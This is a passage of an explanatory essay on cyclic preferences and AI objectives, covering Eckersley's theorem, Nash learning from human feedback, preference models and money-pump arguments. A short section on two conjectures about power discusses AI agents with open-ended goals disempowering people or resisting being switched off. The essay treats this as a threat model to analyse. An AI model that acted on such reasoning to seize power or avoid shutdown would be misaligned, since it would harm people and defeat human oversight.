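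With three verdicts, at least one has at least a one-in-three chance of being violated. The minimum is 25 per cent with the four populations and 5 per cent with twenty verdicts. The bound cannot be any higher. For the three pains, a system could give equal probability to the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each ranking violates a different verdict, so each verdict has exactly a one-in-three chance of being violated.

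The bound is weak for long series. Temkin's 50 steps from torture to mosquito bites, plus the final comparison between the two, form a cycle of 51 verdicts. The chances of violation must add up to at least 100 per cent, but if they are spread evenly, a system could be 98 per cent sure of every verdict. If its designer told it to consult a person whenever it was less than 95 per cent sure, it would never do so, and it could follow its verdicts all the way round the cycle. A rule of acting only on verdicts that are more than 95 per cent certain prevents this in cycles of up to 20 verdicts, but not in longer ones. The designer could instead concentrate the doubt on a few steps, but the theorem gives no reason to suspect one step more than another.

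### How to act on an uncertain objective

A system has to do something even when it cannot rank its options. Eckersley lists several possibilities:

- do nothing
- ask a person
- choose at random
- search for another option that is clearly better
- treat the unranked options as equally good
- do research that might break the tie

He thinks none of these is ideal, but that some will be workable in particular applications.

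If a hospital's system does nothing because it cannot decide who should receive a donated liver, the liver may go to waste. Treating unranked options as equal can also go wrong. Suppose a system prefers mosquito bites to torture but does not rank the intermediate pain against either. Unless it keeps track of what it has given up, it might exchange the bites for the intermediate pain and then exchange that for torture.

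*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) discusses handling hard choices by asking people or by choosing at random. A self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be useless and dangerous. Tossing a coin is reasonable when choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, but it seems wrong for the student in Jean-Paul Sartre's example, who must either join the Free French or stay with his elderly mother.

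Uncertainty can give a system a reason to ask a person what to do when there is time. Benavoli and colleagues model an assistant that wants to satisfy a person's preferences and can act at once, do nothing or let the person decide. If the person sometimes makes mistakes and the assistant treats its estimate of her preferences as exact, it always does better by not letting her decide. Letting her decide can be best only if the assistant takes its uncertainty into account. In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy choices to learn from, an assistant that used only its best estimate never let the person decide.

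A further difficulty is that the system's choices depend on how it uses its probabilities over rankings. Let A be torture, B the milder but longer pain, and C the mosquito bites. Suppose the system gives the ranking A, B, C a probability of 40 per cent, and the rankings B, C, A and C, A, B 30 per cent each.

- If it compares pairs and picks the option more likely to be better, it prefers A to B (70 per cent), B to C (70 per cent) and C to A (60 per cent), so its choices form a cycle.
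- If it picks the option most likely to be the best on the menu, it chooses A when all three are available, because A has a 40 per cent chance of being best. If B is removed, it chooses C. Its choices now depend on the menu.
- If it gives an option 2 points for coming first in a ranking and 1 for coming second, and then averages over the rankings, A scores 1.1, B scores 1.0 and C scores 0.9. This is an ordinary utility function again, and it puts torture first.

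The system could also draw one ranking at random and stick to it. It would then act like a system with an ordinary utility function, and nobody could know in advance which verdict it would violate.

### Two conjectures about power

Eckersley ends with two unproven conjectures. The first is that powerful agents with certain, open-ended objectives, for which more is always better, will try to disable or disempower other agents in nearly all cases. The second is that powerful agents with uncertain objectives will not do this unless the other agents are a probable threat to a wide range of objectives.

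The first has a familiar rationale. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible has a use for everyone's metal, and people might switch it off, so it has a reason to take power from them. But the goal the agent is certain of also matters. If it were certain that its goal was for as many people as possible to govern themselves, taking power from them would usually defeat that goal.

The second conjecture is less convincing. Suppose an agent does not know whether it should make paperclips or staples. It cannot make either if somebody switches it off, so anyone who could do that threatens both objectives. Eckersley's exception would then apply, and the agent could still try to disempower those people. Uncertainty helps in the model by Benavoli and colleagues because the assistant is trying to provide what a person wants but is uncertain what that is. The person has information the assistant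 needs, which gives the assistant a reason to keep the person in charge that the paperclip agent does not have.

### Ignorance, conflict or comparison

Both versions of Eckersley's proposal keep transitivity, but they suit different explanations of a cycle. One gives up completeness by leaving some pairs of options unranked, which suits someone who thinks the values conflict and nothing settles the matter. The other gives up certainty by using a probability distribution over rankings, which suits someone who thinks one ranking is correct but does not know which.

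Wang insists on this distinction. Experts might be certain and agree that no exact exchange rate between fairness and efficiency is correct, in which case the system would have no true rate to learn. Wang suggests giving an agent several reward models with slightly different weights, and letting it prefer one option to another only when all the models agree. For the three pains, a model with the ranking C, A, B and another with B, C, A agree only that C is better than A. The agent would therefore prefer mosquito bites to torture and leave the intermediate pain unranked against both. These two gaps are the fewest that Eckersley's theorem allows. Wang offers this as a concept and has not tested it.

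In *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion* (2022), Hájek and Rabinowicz also start from a set of permissible rankings, but they count how many agree. If nearly all of them put one option above another, it is "almost better". This gives the figures in Eckersley's bound another meaning. In a cycle of 20 verdicts, 19 out of 20 rankings could support each verdict even if nobody is ignorant of anything. They use the idea to resist the repugnant conclusion, arguing that some of the apparent improvements leading to it are only almost improvements.

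Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, reply with another series of steps towards the repugnant conclusion, built from weaker and more compelling assumptions. They argue that Hájek and Rabinowicz can resist it in a principled way only by giving implausible weight to inequality. Hájek and Rabinowicz would then have to accept that one population is not worse than another of the same size in which everyone is better off.

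Someone who holds the Essentially Comparative View would reject both explanations of the cycle and say that all the verdicts are correct. The judgments about pain seem to fit this view better than they fit a conflict. Temkin's audiences answered each question about pain readily and almost unanimously, whereas a person torn between the pyramids and the panda hesitates. Asking people for help would not break the cycle, because they would confidently confirm each verdict. On this view, a system that assigned a one-in-three chance of error to one of those verdicts would be treating a correct verdict as uncertain.

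Temkin is now unsure which principle to give up, which is closer to Eckersley's position. But transitivity is one of those principles, and Eckersley's distribution gives no probability to its failing, because every ranking in the distribution is transitive. A designer could include that possibility by giving the cycle a probability q. The verdicts' chances of being violated would then have to add up to only 1 − q, and the bound would fall to (1 − q)/n. With three verdicts and a 40 per cent chance that the cycle is correct, the bound would be 20 per cent instead of 33. The objective would also have to store the cycle as verdicts on pairs, because no ranking contains it.

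## Nash learning from human feedback: training without a reward

An objective that preserves a preference cycle has to represent it as comparisons between pairs of options. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) proposed training a language model directly on such comparisons instead of fitting a reward function.

### From comparisons to a game

The method begins with a pairwise preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and returns the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first response. Developers can start with a language model prompted to choose the better of two answers, then train it on human comparisons. The model doesn't score responses individually, so it can represent all three judgments about pain unchanged: 88 per cent prefer torture (A) to the milder, longer pain (B), 88 per cent prefer B to the mosquito bites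 (C), and 95 per cent prefer C to A.

With unlimited data, the preference model's prediction for each pair approaches the true percentage, however often annotators saw the other pairs. The Bradley–Terry reward's ranking of the three pains, by contrast, reversed when the mix of comparisons changed. A preference model still needs some data on each pair. If nobody compares torture with mosquito bites, its prediction for that pair is a guess.

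The next step turns the preference model into a game. Each of two players has a policy, which here means a probability for each possible response. Both draw a response, and the first player's payoff is the chance that people prefer its response to the other player's. The second player gets the remainder, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Training looks for the policy that does best against its most damaging opponent:

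max over π of min over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

If both players use this policy, neither can do better by switching, which makes it a Nash equilibrium.

### Why an equilibrium always exists

When the number of responses is finite, an equilibrium exists by a theorem John von Neumann proved in 1928. In such a game, the highest payoff v that the first player can guarantee equals the lowest payoff the second player can hold the first to. The players have the same options, so the second player can also guarantee v, which holds the first to 1 − v. Therefore v = 1 − v, which makes v one half. So some policy wins at least half the time against every alternative, even if the preferences form a cycle.

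The policy may have to choose at random to achieve this. Always choosing the mosquito bites guarantees only 12 per cent, because an opponent could choose B. Always choosing B also guarantees 12 per cent, and always choosing torture guarantees 5 per cent.

The same solution is also called the von Neumann winner in research on learning from comparisons and a maximal lottery in voting theory (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, 2026). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also describes the goal of this kind of training as a von Neumann winner. In the voting version, responses are candidates, annotators are voters, and the lottery gives each candidate a probability of being elected.

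If a majority prefers one candidate to each of the others, that candidate is a Condorcet winner, and the lottery elects it with certainty. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that if there are no ties and no Condorcet winner, the equilibrium gives positive probability to at least three responses.

A cycle among inferior options therefore doesn't affect the outcome. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats each of them with 51 to 53 per cent of the vote, and the equilibrium always produces the fourth. Likewise, if "no pain at all" were available, the equilibrium would always produce it rather than any of the three pains. The rule also means that when 51 per cent of people prefer one of two responses, the equilibrium never produces the other. Liu and colleagues argue that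 Nash learning can preserve minority preferences, but this holds only when there is no Condorcet winner.

### Torture almost a third of the time

Subtracting one half from each preference probability gives the payoffs for the three pains, with a tie counting as zero.

| Choice | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (torture) | 0 | 0.38 | −0.45 |
| B (milder, longer pain) | −0.38 | 0 | 0.38 |
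| C (mosquito bites) | 0.45 | −0.38 | 0 |

Let a, b and c be the equilibrium probabilities of the three options. A cycle of three has no Condorcet winner, so the equilibrium uses all of them. Each must then have an average payoff of zero against the mixture, because an opponent could exploit any option that did better:

- A: 0.38b − 0.45c = 0
- B: −0.38a + 0.38c = 0
- C: 0.45a − 0.38b = 0

So a = c and b = (0.45/0.38)a ≈ 1.18a. The equilibrium chooses A, B and C about 31, 37 and 31 per cent of the time. It chooses torture almost a third of the time, although 95 per cent of annotators prefer the mosquito bites.

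Stronger agreement that the mosquito bites are better than torture would hardly make torture less likely. In a cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. If everyone preferred the mosquito bites to torture, B's probability would rise to 40 per cent, but torture's would still be 30 per cent. Torture would become rare only if annotators became less sure that B is better than the mosquito bites.

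The lottery also depends on which options are available, although the verdicts on pairs do not. If B were unavailable, the system would always choose the mosquito bites. Adding B raises the chance of torture from zero to 31 per cent.

In other respects the equilibrium behaves better than a reward. Adding a near-copy of B made the Bradley–Terry reward rank torture first, but in the equilibrium the two copies share B's 37 per cent. Munos and colleagues also point out that the equilibrium changes smoothly as the population changes. Suppose three groups rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. If the first group makes up 34 per cent of annotators and the others 33 per cent each, a reward fitted to data in which every pair is compared equally often ranks A first, and strong enough training on that reward would make the system choose A nearly every time. If the second group has the 34 per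 cent instead, the system would choose B. In both cases the equilibrium gives each option a probability of about a third.

A lottery can be a fair compromise in a disagreement like this. Each group gets its favourite about a third of the time, so none can complain that the system ignored it. People accept concert ticket lotteries for similar reasons, though few would accept a lottery in which the losers were tortured.

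The defence is weaker when the cycle consists of one person's considered judgments, because there are no rival groups to be fair to. Whichever option the lottery picks, the evaluator thinks another available option is clearly better. A defender could reply that this is true of any choice from a cycle, and that the lottery at least never loses more than half the time. But this guarantee matters most when an opponent can exploit a predictable choice, as in rock-paper-scissors, and a doctor who always spares the patient from torture has no such opponent.

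The payoffs also measure only how many people agree, not how much is at stake. This affects Nash learning even when preferences contain no cycle. In an example from Munos and colleagues, a Bradley–Terry model fits three responses perfectly, with scores of 0, 2.2 and 0.69. Suppose a system must either always give the third response, or give the first response two-thirds of the time and the second response one-third of the time. A reward-maximizing system would choose the mixture, because its average score is higher, at 0.73 against 0.69. Nash learning would choose the third response, because people prefer it to the mixture in 50 out of 99 comparisons.

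### Training toward the equilibrium

Training a system to beat its own latest version may not find the equilibrium. If the system always chose the mosquito bites, it could win by switching to B, then to torture, then back to the mosquito bites. Many standard methods cycle like this, and only the average of their successive versions approaches the equilibrium, so developers would have to keep many past versions of a large language model.

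Munos and colleagues avoid this with an algorithm called Nash-MD. Its opponent is a blend of the current model and a fixed reference model, which is usually the model as it was before this stage of training. Each update has four steps:

1. Draw a prompt.
2. Generate one response from the current model and another from the blend.
3. Ask the preference model for the chance that people would prefer the current model's response.
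4. Make that response more likely if the chance is above one half and less likely if it is below, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

The preference model's output acts as a reward in each update, but a given response's score changes with the opponent. With the penalty, there is exactly one equilibrium. Munos and colleagues prove that the current policy itself converges to this equilibrium in an idealized version that adjusts the probability of every response separately. Their bound on the policy's distance from the equilibrium is inversely proportional to the number of updates.

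The penalty does not reliably keep torture rare, even if the reference model rarely chooses it. At the equilibrium, an option's probability is proportional to its probability under the reference model times e^(w/τ), where w is its chance of winning against the equilibrium policy and τ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference model chooses torture 1 per cent of the time and splits the rest evenly between B and C. Torture stays at about 1 per cent when τ is 1, but training raises it to about 16 per cent when τ is 0.1.

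Munos and colleagues tested the method on summarizing online posts, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. Their best Nash-MD model won 60 per cent of comparisons with a model trained on a reward, but a version that always trained against the reference model won only 15 per cent. They did not tune the methods, and they present the experiment as a demonstration, not as evidence that Nash learning is superior.

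### Where the cycles come from

The case for Nash learning is stronger if cycles are common in human feedback, but some cycles between policies are not evidence that people's values are cyclic. Munos and colleagues give an example with nine responses, numbered from worst to best. One policy picks with equal probability among responses 2, 4 and 9, another among 1, 6 and 8, and a third among 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second in five of nine pairings, and the second beats the third and the third beats the first just as often. Nobody's ranking of the responses is cyclic, and the equilibrium is to give response 9 every time.

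Cycles between responses are the main difficulty. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, a reward can match the majority's preference on every pair if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. They assume that each person has a strict ranking, so every cycle in their theory comes from disagreement between people. Three responses can be ranked in six ways, and in their simulations about 6 per cent of the ways to divide a population among those rankings produced a cycle.

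The chance grows quickly with the number of responses. For n responses and at least three annotators, Liu and colleagues prove that the chance of at least one cycle is no lower than

1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. A simple case suggests why. If three people each pick one of the six rankings of three responses at random, 12 of the 216 combinations produce a cycle, or one in 18. Thirty responses contain ten separate groups of three, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least 1 − (17/18)^10, or about 44 per cent. With 300 responses, it is more than 99 per cent.

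The theorem assumes that annotators' rankings are independent. The rankings may be completely random or follow the Luce model, which gives each response a weight. In that model, each annotator builds a ranking by repeatedly drawing the next response with probability proportional to its weight. The weights must stay within fixed limits as the number of responses grows, so no response can be overwhelmingly better than the rest.

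These assumptions make the result less damaging to rewards than it sounds. In the Luce model, the chance that a random person ranks x above y is x's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry model, with the logarithm of each weight as the score. A single reward would therefore fit the population perfectly, and the cycles appear only because a small panel is an unrepresentative sample. For any fixed set of responses with different weights, a large enough panel would almost certainly have no cycle. By contrast, a larger sample of the population in the earlier example, with its three equal groups, would still show that cycle.

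A cycle also matters less if it lies among bad responses. Liu and colleagues partly answer this objection by proving that a Condorcet winner becomes unlikely as the number of responses, n, grows. With three annotators, the probability falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n. But this theorem uses the same models of how people rank responses, so it also depends on the panel being small.

Most of this research attributes cyclic preferences to disagreement between people. Munos and colleagues show that averaging the preferences of consistent individuals can produce a cycle, and leave open whether individuals have cycles of their own. Ma and colleagues also start from differences between voters. Liu and colleagues rule out individual cycles because they think it would be impossible to align a system with someone who had them. Temkin's examples raise the possibility of such individual cycles, which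 the theorem does not address.

We can sometimes tell from the percentages which kind of cycle it is. A person with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three judgments in a cycle, so if everyone is consistent, the percentages add up to at most 200. With three equal groups, they add up to exactly 200. The three-pain percentages add up to 271, so at least 71 per cent of people must accept the whole cycle. Random slips by consistent people could not push the expected total above 200. The annotators for each pair must come from the same population, but no single annotator has to judge all three pairs.

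Any cycle in a complete set of verdicts without ties can be detected by checking groups of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. The same step can shorten any longer cycle, and Liu and colleagues prove the general result. If people judged every pair among the 51 lives in Temkin's series from torture to mosquito bites, three of those lives would have to form a cycle.

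### Storing a ranking and a cycle together

A preference model that reads two responses together must run about K² times to compare K responses. The General Preference Model, which Huang and colleagues build on, processes each response once and represents it as a list of numbers. With two numbers per response, we can picture each one as an arrow from the centre of a clock face. The score of one response over another is the product of the two arrows' lengths and the sine of the angle from the first arrow to the second. Each response therefore beats those less than half a turn ahead of it and loses to those less than half a turn behind.

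Three arrows a third of a turn apart form a cycle. If the arrows for torture and the mosquito bites are each 1.86 long and the arrow for B is 1.24 long, the scores are 2, 2 and 3, which are the log-odds in the three-pain example.

With two numbers per response, no option can beat every member of a cycle, because it would need them all within half a turn of the clock and they are spread around it. Using more numbers can allow such a winner, but Huang and colleagues prove that some arrangements of a cycle still rule it out. Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model adds an ordinary reward to the arrows, following the split into a transitive and a cyclic part that Balduzzi and colleagues described. "No pain at all" can then win because its reward is high, while the arrows represent the cycle among the three pains.

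Huang and colleagues constructed preference cycles to test the model. They took responses already rated for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, chose groups of three, and compared each pair on a different quality, so that each response beat one of the others and lost to the other. This resembles Temkin's view that different factors matter in different comparisons, but here the researchers chose the factors. In another test, they added a fourth response that beat all three. The hybrid model and the General Preference Model both learned to recognize this winner before they learned the cycle. The hybrid model recognized it sooner and was more accurate by the end of training.

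The evidence from ordinary feedback is less direct. RewardBench 2 tests whether a model can pick out good responses in areas such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. The table shows average scores for preference models built on two small language models. For the General Preference Model and the hybrid, it shows the better score from two sizes.

| Base model | Bradley–Terry | General Preference Model | Hybrid |
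|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

Huang and colleagues highlight questions with several equally good answers, on which the larger hybrid scored 74.5 per cent and the Bradley–Terry model 73.5. But every score in this category is a multiple of 1/102, so the hybrid's lead appears to be a single question.

They also used the preference models to train language models. With the Gemma-based hybrid, the trained model reached a length-corrected win rate of 44.75 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0 and a win rate of 46.8 per cent on Arena-Hard. On Arena-Hard, training with a Bradley–Terry reward reached 40.9 per cent and training with the General Preference Model reached 42.1 per cent. These gains are useful, but they do not show that human judgments contain real cycles. Both benchmarks use GPT models to compare responses with those of a fixed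 competitor, so a system gets no credit for representing a cycle.

The training schedule is evidence to the contrary. The best results came from giving extra weight to the reward at first and adding the cyclic part gradually. With the published settings, the cyclic part has no weight in the first of three rounds, 29 per cent of its normal weight in the second and 42 per cent in the third. When Huang and colleagues emphasized the cyclic part early instead, performance fell. They also found that the arrows did not average to zero, although their theory requires this, and they acknowledge that the supposedly cyclic part may contain some of the ranking. The extra numbers may simply have given the model a more flexible way to fit ordinary preferences. A direct test would compare the models on sets of three responses that people judge in a cycle.

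### More freedom, more errors to exploit

The flexibility that lets a preference model store cycles can also let it store mistakes. Training searches for responses that the model rates highly, so it tends to find the places where the model is wrong. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, compare the possible errors in a simple case. There are K responses, annotators judge every pair n times, and the true preferences fit a single reward:

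P(i preferred to j) = 1/2 + r(i) − r(j)

An unrestricted preference model estimates the preference between two responses from only the n judgments of that pair. A reward model estimates each response's score from its comparisons with all K − 1 other responses, so chance errors tend to cancel out. Formenti and colleagues derive an upper bound on the largest error of each model, and the unrestricted model's bound is larger by a factor of order √K. With 100 responses and 100 judgments per pair, the bounds at 95 per cent confidence are about 25 percentage points for the preference model and 4 for the reward model.

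These are only limits on the errors, and the example favours the reward model by assuming that a reward fits. A neural network also doesn't learn each pair separately, since learning from one comparison affects its predictions for others. If the preferences really form a cycle, as in the three-pain example, more data can't correct a reward model. A preference model is therefore a better choice when cycles are strong and data are plentiful, and a reward model when cycles are weak or data are scarce.

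Developers can also look for the errors before a model learns to exploit them in training. Formenti and colleagues trained several preference models and measured how much their predictions differed. On the tenth of comparisons where the models disagreed most, their average prediction was wrong 41 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent overall. Sending these comparisons to human annotators would use their time better than sending random ones, but it would miss errors that all the models share.

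### A random walk instead of a contest

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, argue that Nash learning is too pessimistic because it optimises against a worst-case opponent. They propose that the system move at random from one response to another, favouring responses that people prefer to the current one. From response x, the chance of moving to y is proportional to y's probability under the reference model times e^U(x,y), where U measures how strongly people prefer y to x. Over many moves, the share of time spent at each response converges, and these shares become the system's policy.

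Koriyama and Liang prove that the shares settle faster when preferences are closer to fitting a single reward. If the fit is nearly perfect, their method and Nash learning give almost the same policy. The first step matches training on a reward equal to each response's average advantage over the alternatives, and the second adds most of the correction for cycles. Developers with nearly transitive data might therefore need only two rounds of training.

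The method does not solve the problem of the three pains. Suppose the reference model gives them equal probability and U is the log-odds. From torture, the walk moves to the mosquito bites 95 per cent of the time. From there it moves to B 88 per cent of the time, and from B it returns to torture 87 per cent of the time. It keeps going round the cycle and spends about 31 per cent of its time at torture, the same probability that the Nash equilibrium gives torture.

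### Verdicts that change with the menu

All these methods assume that the preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available. The preference model of Munos and colleagues takes a prompt and two responses as input, so a third option cannot affect its output unless the prompt mentions it. This works for fixed pairwise preferences that form a cycle, but not for menu-dependent value.

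In Voorhoeve's example of three groups of patients, the principle he examines produces a cycle of pairwise choices, but it favours the 10,000 people with a considerable impairment when all three groups are options. Nash learning would use only the pairwise choices. If annotators agreed equally strongly about each pair, the equilibrium would treat each group a third of the time instead of always treating the 10,000.

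Collecting judgments from larger menus does not help if the method then merges them across menus. Ma and colleagues let the verdict on a pair vary with the menu, but they combine these verdicts into a single payoff, for example by averaging them. If everyone preferred x to y on one menu and y to x on another, the average would be a tie, which is wrong for both menus.

A developer could keep verdicts from different menus separate by listing the available options in the prompt. Each menu would then have its own game and its own equilibrium, and annotators would have to see the whole menu when they judged a pair. This is feasible for three groups of patients but much harder for open-ended writing, where the menu contains every response the model could give.

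## A money pump against an agent with comparative values

An agent that acts on a cycle of values is vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own lights even though it prefers to make each trade. Many philosophers and economists have taken this to show that cyclic preferences are irrational.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells the original example, which dates from 1955. A university has three contracts for a new professor:

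- A: a full professorship at $5,000
- B: an associate professorship at $5,500
- C: an assistant professorship at $6,000

She prefers A to B and B to C, because the extra prestige is worth $500 to her each time. But she prefers C to A, because $1,000 is a lot of money. She holds contract A, and the dean offers her C in exchange for A and $20. She accepts. He then offers B for C and another $20, and finally A for B and another $20. She accepts both offers, so she has contract A again but is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the same offers.

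The fees have to be small enough not to change her preferences. Gustafsson assumes that anyone who prefers one thing to another would give up something to get it. The fee does not have to be money, and charging for only one of the swaps would be enough.

### Looking ahead

The philosopher Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that the professor could see where the trades were leading and refuse. If only the dean knows what is coming, the professor's loss may just show that she lacked information. In a fair test, she knows about all the offers in advance. She can then use backward induction, working out what she would do at the last offer, using that to decide what she would do at the one before, and so on back to the start.

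Suppose the offers end as soon as she refuses one.

1. At the last offer, she would swap B for A and pay the fee.
2. At the second offer, accepting would therefore leave her with A and $60 poorer, while refusing would leave her with C and $20 poorer. She prefers C, so she would refuse.
3. At the first offer, accepting would therefore get her C for $20, which she prefers to A.

She buys C and stops. This is an ordinary purchase, because she prefers what she bought to what she gave up. Rabinowicz shows in *Money Pump with Foresight* that no pump of this kind can leave such an agent with something it likes less than what it had at the start. The agent correctly predicts where its trades will end, so it would not begin them if it disliked the result.

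The same paper describes a pump that does work on her. The dean now makes offers in three rounds, and if she refuses a swap, he offers it again in the next round. He always offers the contract she prefers to the one she has, so she would accept in the last round. Accepting in an earlier round therefore means making one more swap in total, which always gets her a contract she prefers. In the first round, for example, accepting leads to three swaps and contract A for $60, while refusing leads to two swaps and contract B for $40. She prefers A even at the higher price, so she makes all three swaps.

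This argument assumes that she would trust herself to choose well even after making a mistake. Under backward induction, refusing the first swap is a mistake, but she has to predict what she would do after refusing it, and she may reasonably expect that after one mistake she would make another.

### Charging the fee first

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) avoid this problem in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*. The professor again starts with contract A and knows all the offers in advance, but this time the offers stop as soon as she accepts one.

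| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay $20 to keep A | A, less $20 | She gets offer 2 |
| 2. Swap A for B | B | She gets offer 3 |
| 3. Swap A for C | C | A |

At offer 3 she would take C, which she prefers to A. At offer 2 she is therefore choosing between B and C, and would take B. At offer 1 she is choosing between B and A with $20 less, so she pays the $20. She could have kept A without paying by refusing all three offers.

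Every choice that backward induction recommends here ends the series, so the argument does not depend on what she would do after a mistake. Suppose it were reasonable to refuse offer 1. She would then reach offer 2 without having made a mistake. Refusing offer 2 as well would be unreasonable, because she would then take C, and she prefers B to C. So she would take B at offer 2. But she prefers A less $20 to B, so it was not reasonable to refuse offer 1. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) also avoid assuming that people choose sensibly after a mistake, in a pump against people who dislike bets with unknown odds.

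The same reasoning can lead the professor to pay more than $1,000,000 if, however much she has already paid, she would always pay one more cent for the contract she prefers. The dean could offer A for $1,000,000.02, then B for $1,000,000.01, then C for $1,000,000.00, and so on down to C for one cent, and she would accept the first offer. Gustafsson (2024), in *The Foresight Response to Money Pumps Refuted in Words of One Syllable*, notes that some philosophers still rely on Schick's reply, although it fails against pumps like this.

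The pump also works on the cycle of judgments about pain. Suppose an agent is choosing for someone who faces an extra mosquito bite a month. The agent can first accept one further bite a month, which ends the offers. If it refuses, it can swap the bites for two years of torture, and if it refuses that too, it can swap them for the milder but much longer pain. At the last offer it would choose the longer pain over the bites. Refusing the second offer would therefore lead to the longer pain, so it would choose torture instead. It therefore accepts the further bite at the first offer to stop itself from choosing torture at the second.

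Gustafsson sets out what the argument assumes, besides preferences that stay the same throughout:

- Margin: someone who prefers X to Y would accept some small cost to get X.
- Backward induction: people reason in this way at any choice they can reach without a mistake.
- Decision-tree separability: what it is reasonable to choose depends only on what one can still reach, not on what one could have had earlier.
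- Unexploitability: it is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
- Preferential invulnerability: if certain preferences would force someone to be irrational in any possible situation, those preferences are always irrational.
- Possibility: the series of offers could occur.

### From cycles to transitivity

Preferences can fail to be transitive without forming a cycle, like those of the baking-contest judge who preferred the first cake to the second and the second to the third. Suppose the judge thinks the first and third cakes are equally good. *Money-Pump Arguments* shows how to turn such preferences into a cycle by using gambles. Here a roll of a die decides which cake the judge gets:

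| Gamble | Roll of 1 or 2 | Roll of 3 or 4 | Roll of 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | First cake | Second cake | Third cake |
| Y | Second cake | Third cake | First cake |
| Z | Third cake | First cake | Second cake |

X gives a better cake than Y on rolls of 1 to 4 and an equally good one on 5 or 6. If a gamble that is sometimes better and never worse is better overall, the judge should prefer X to Y. Likewise, the judge should prefer Y to Z and Z to X. These preferences form a cycle, so the pump works on the judge too, although all three gambles give the same chance of each cake.

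The argument fails if the judge has a preferential gap between the first and third cakes, because then neither gamble in a pair is at least as good as the other on every roll. Gustafsson handles gaps with a separate money pump, which needs further assumptions.

### Committing to a plan

In 1990 the philosopher Edward McClennen proposed resolute choice as a way to escape such pumps. The professor looks at all the results she could reach, picks an acceptable one and follows the plan that leads to it. If she picks A, she refuses all three offers and keeps A without paying anything. This violates separability, since at offer 3 she turns down C only because of a plan she made earlier.

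Her cycle makes it hard to pick a result, since each contract is worse than one of the others. One rule that Gustafsson discusses excludes an option only if some other option is better than it and better than everything it beats. This rules out A less $20, because A is better than both that and B. But the rule allows A, B and C, so a designer can't use it to predict which of the three the agent will aim for. For the three pains, the rule allows torture. Rabinowicz calls a cycle "vicious" if no option is acceptable when all of them are available, which leaves the agent with no plan to commit to.

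*Money-Pump Arguments* distinguishes six versions of resolute choice and rejects them all. Three of them, with Gustafsson's replies, are:

- The professor still prefers C at offer 3 but turns it down. This is irrational, because she is acting against everything she cares about at that moment.
- She changes her preferences to fit the plan. But if she has to give up the cycle to avoid the loss, that supports the case against the cycle.
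- She makes herself unable to depart from the plan. But this adds an option that the original series of offers did not include, and the dean could make it cost more than $20.

Rabinowicz disagrees that keeping to a plan always changes the problem, because a resolute person still decides at every step and could depart from the plan. He regards resoluteness as a form of self-control, which is useful but which rationality doesn't require.

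These replies are about whether a resolute person is rational, which matters less to a designer. An agent programmed to finish its plans will keep A, but its choices can no longer be predicted from its preferences alone. An observer who knows only that it prefers C to A would wrongly expect it to take C. The designer must also decide when the agent may abandon a plan. If it never does, it can't respond to new information, but if it does so whenever it would prefer something else, the pump works again.

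### Remembering what it turned down

Instead of making a plan, an agent could remember which options it has turned down and never choose anything worse than one of them. By offer 3, the professor has turned down B, and C is worse than B, so she keeps A. At offer 2, she has already turned down A less $20, and B is worse than that, so she refuses B. She can foresee that she will end up with A, so she has no reason to pay at offer 1.

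This rule violates separability too. An agent that satisfies separability can remember everything, but it can't treat a lost option as a reason for choosing one remaining option over another. A forum post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, therefore goes too far when it objects that separability amounts to assuming that agents have no memory. Gustafsson defends ignoring lost options by comparing them to sunk costs. At offer 3, B is gone whatever the professor does, so he sees no reason for her to turn down a contract she prefers.

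A more elaborate pump defeats the rule in many cases. Gustafsson designed it for agents who avoid any step that might lead to a result they would reject if they could choose from all the possible results. Suppose the professor has an equal chance of getting A, B or C, and can pay $20 to end the offers. If she refuses, a random draw decides her contract, and the dean then offers, for $40, to swap it for the contract she prefers to it. She would swap A for C, B for A, or C for B. She would then still have an equal chance of each contract but be $40 poorer, so she pays the $20. The record may not help, because the only thing she would have turned down before the draw is a gamble. A plan to refuse the swap would still work.

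A record also makes the agent harder to predict. If two copies of the same system both hold contract A, one that has just started would accept C, but one that turned down B earlier would refuse it. The record can also leave the agent with nothing to choose. If options come and go, it may eventually have turned down something better than each option it has left. The designer then needs another rule for when the agent should ignore the record, and ignoring it can make the agent exploitable again.

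### Does exploitation show that the values are wrong?

One can also accept that the pump works but deny that it discredits the preferences. Rabinowicz argues that we should judge preferences by the reasons for them as well as by their effects. If someone has good reasons for each preference in a cycle, the cycle may not be irrational just because others can exploit it.

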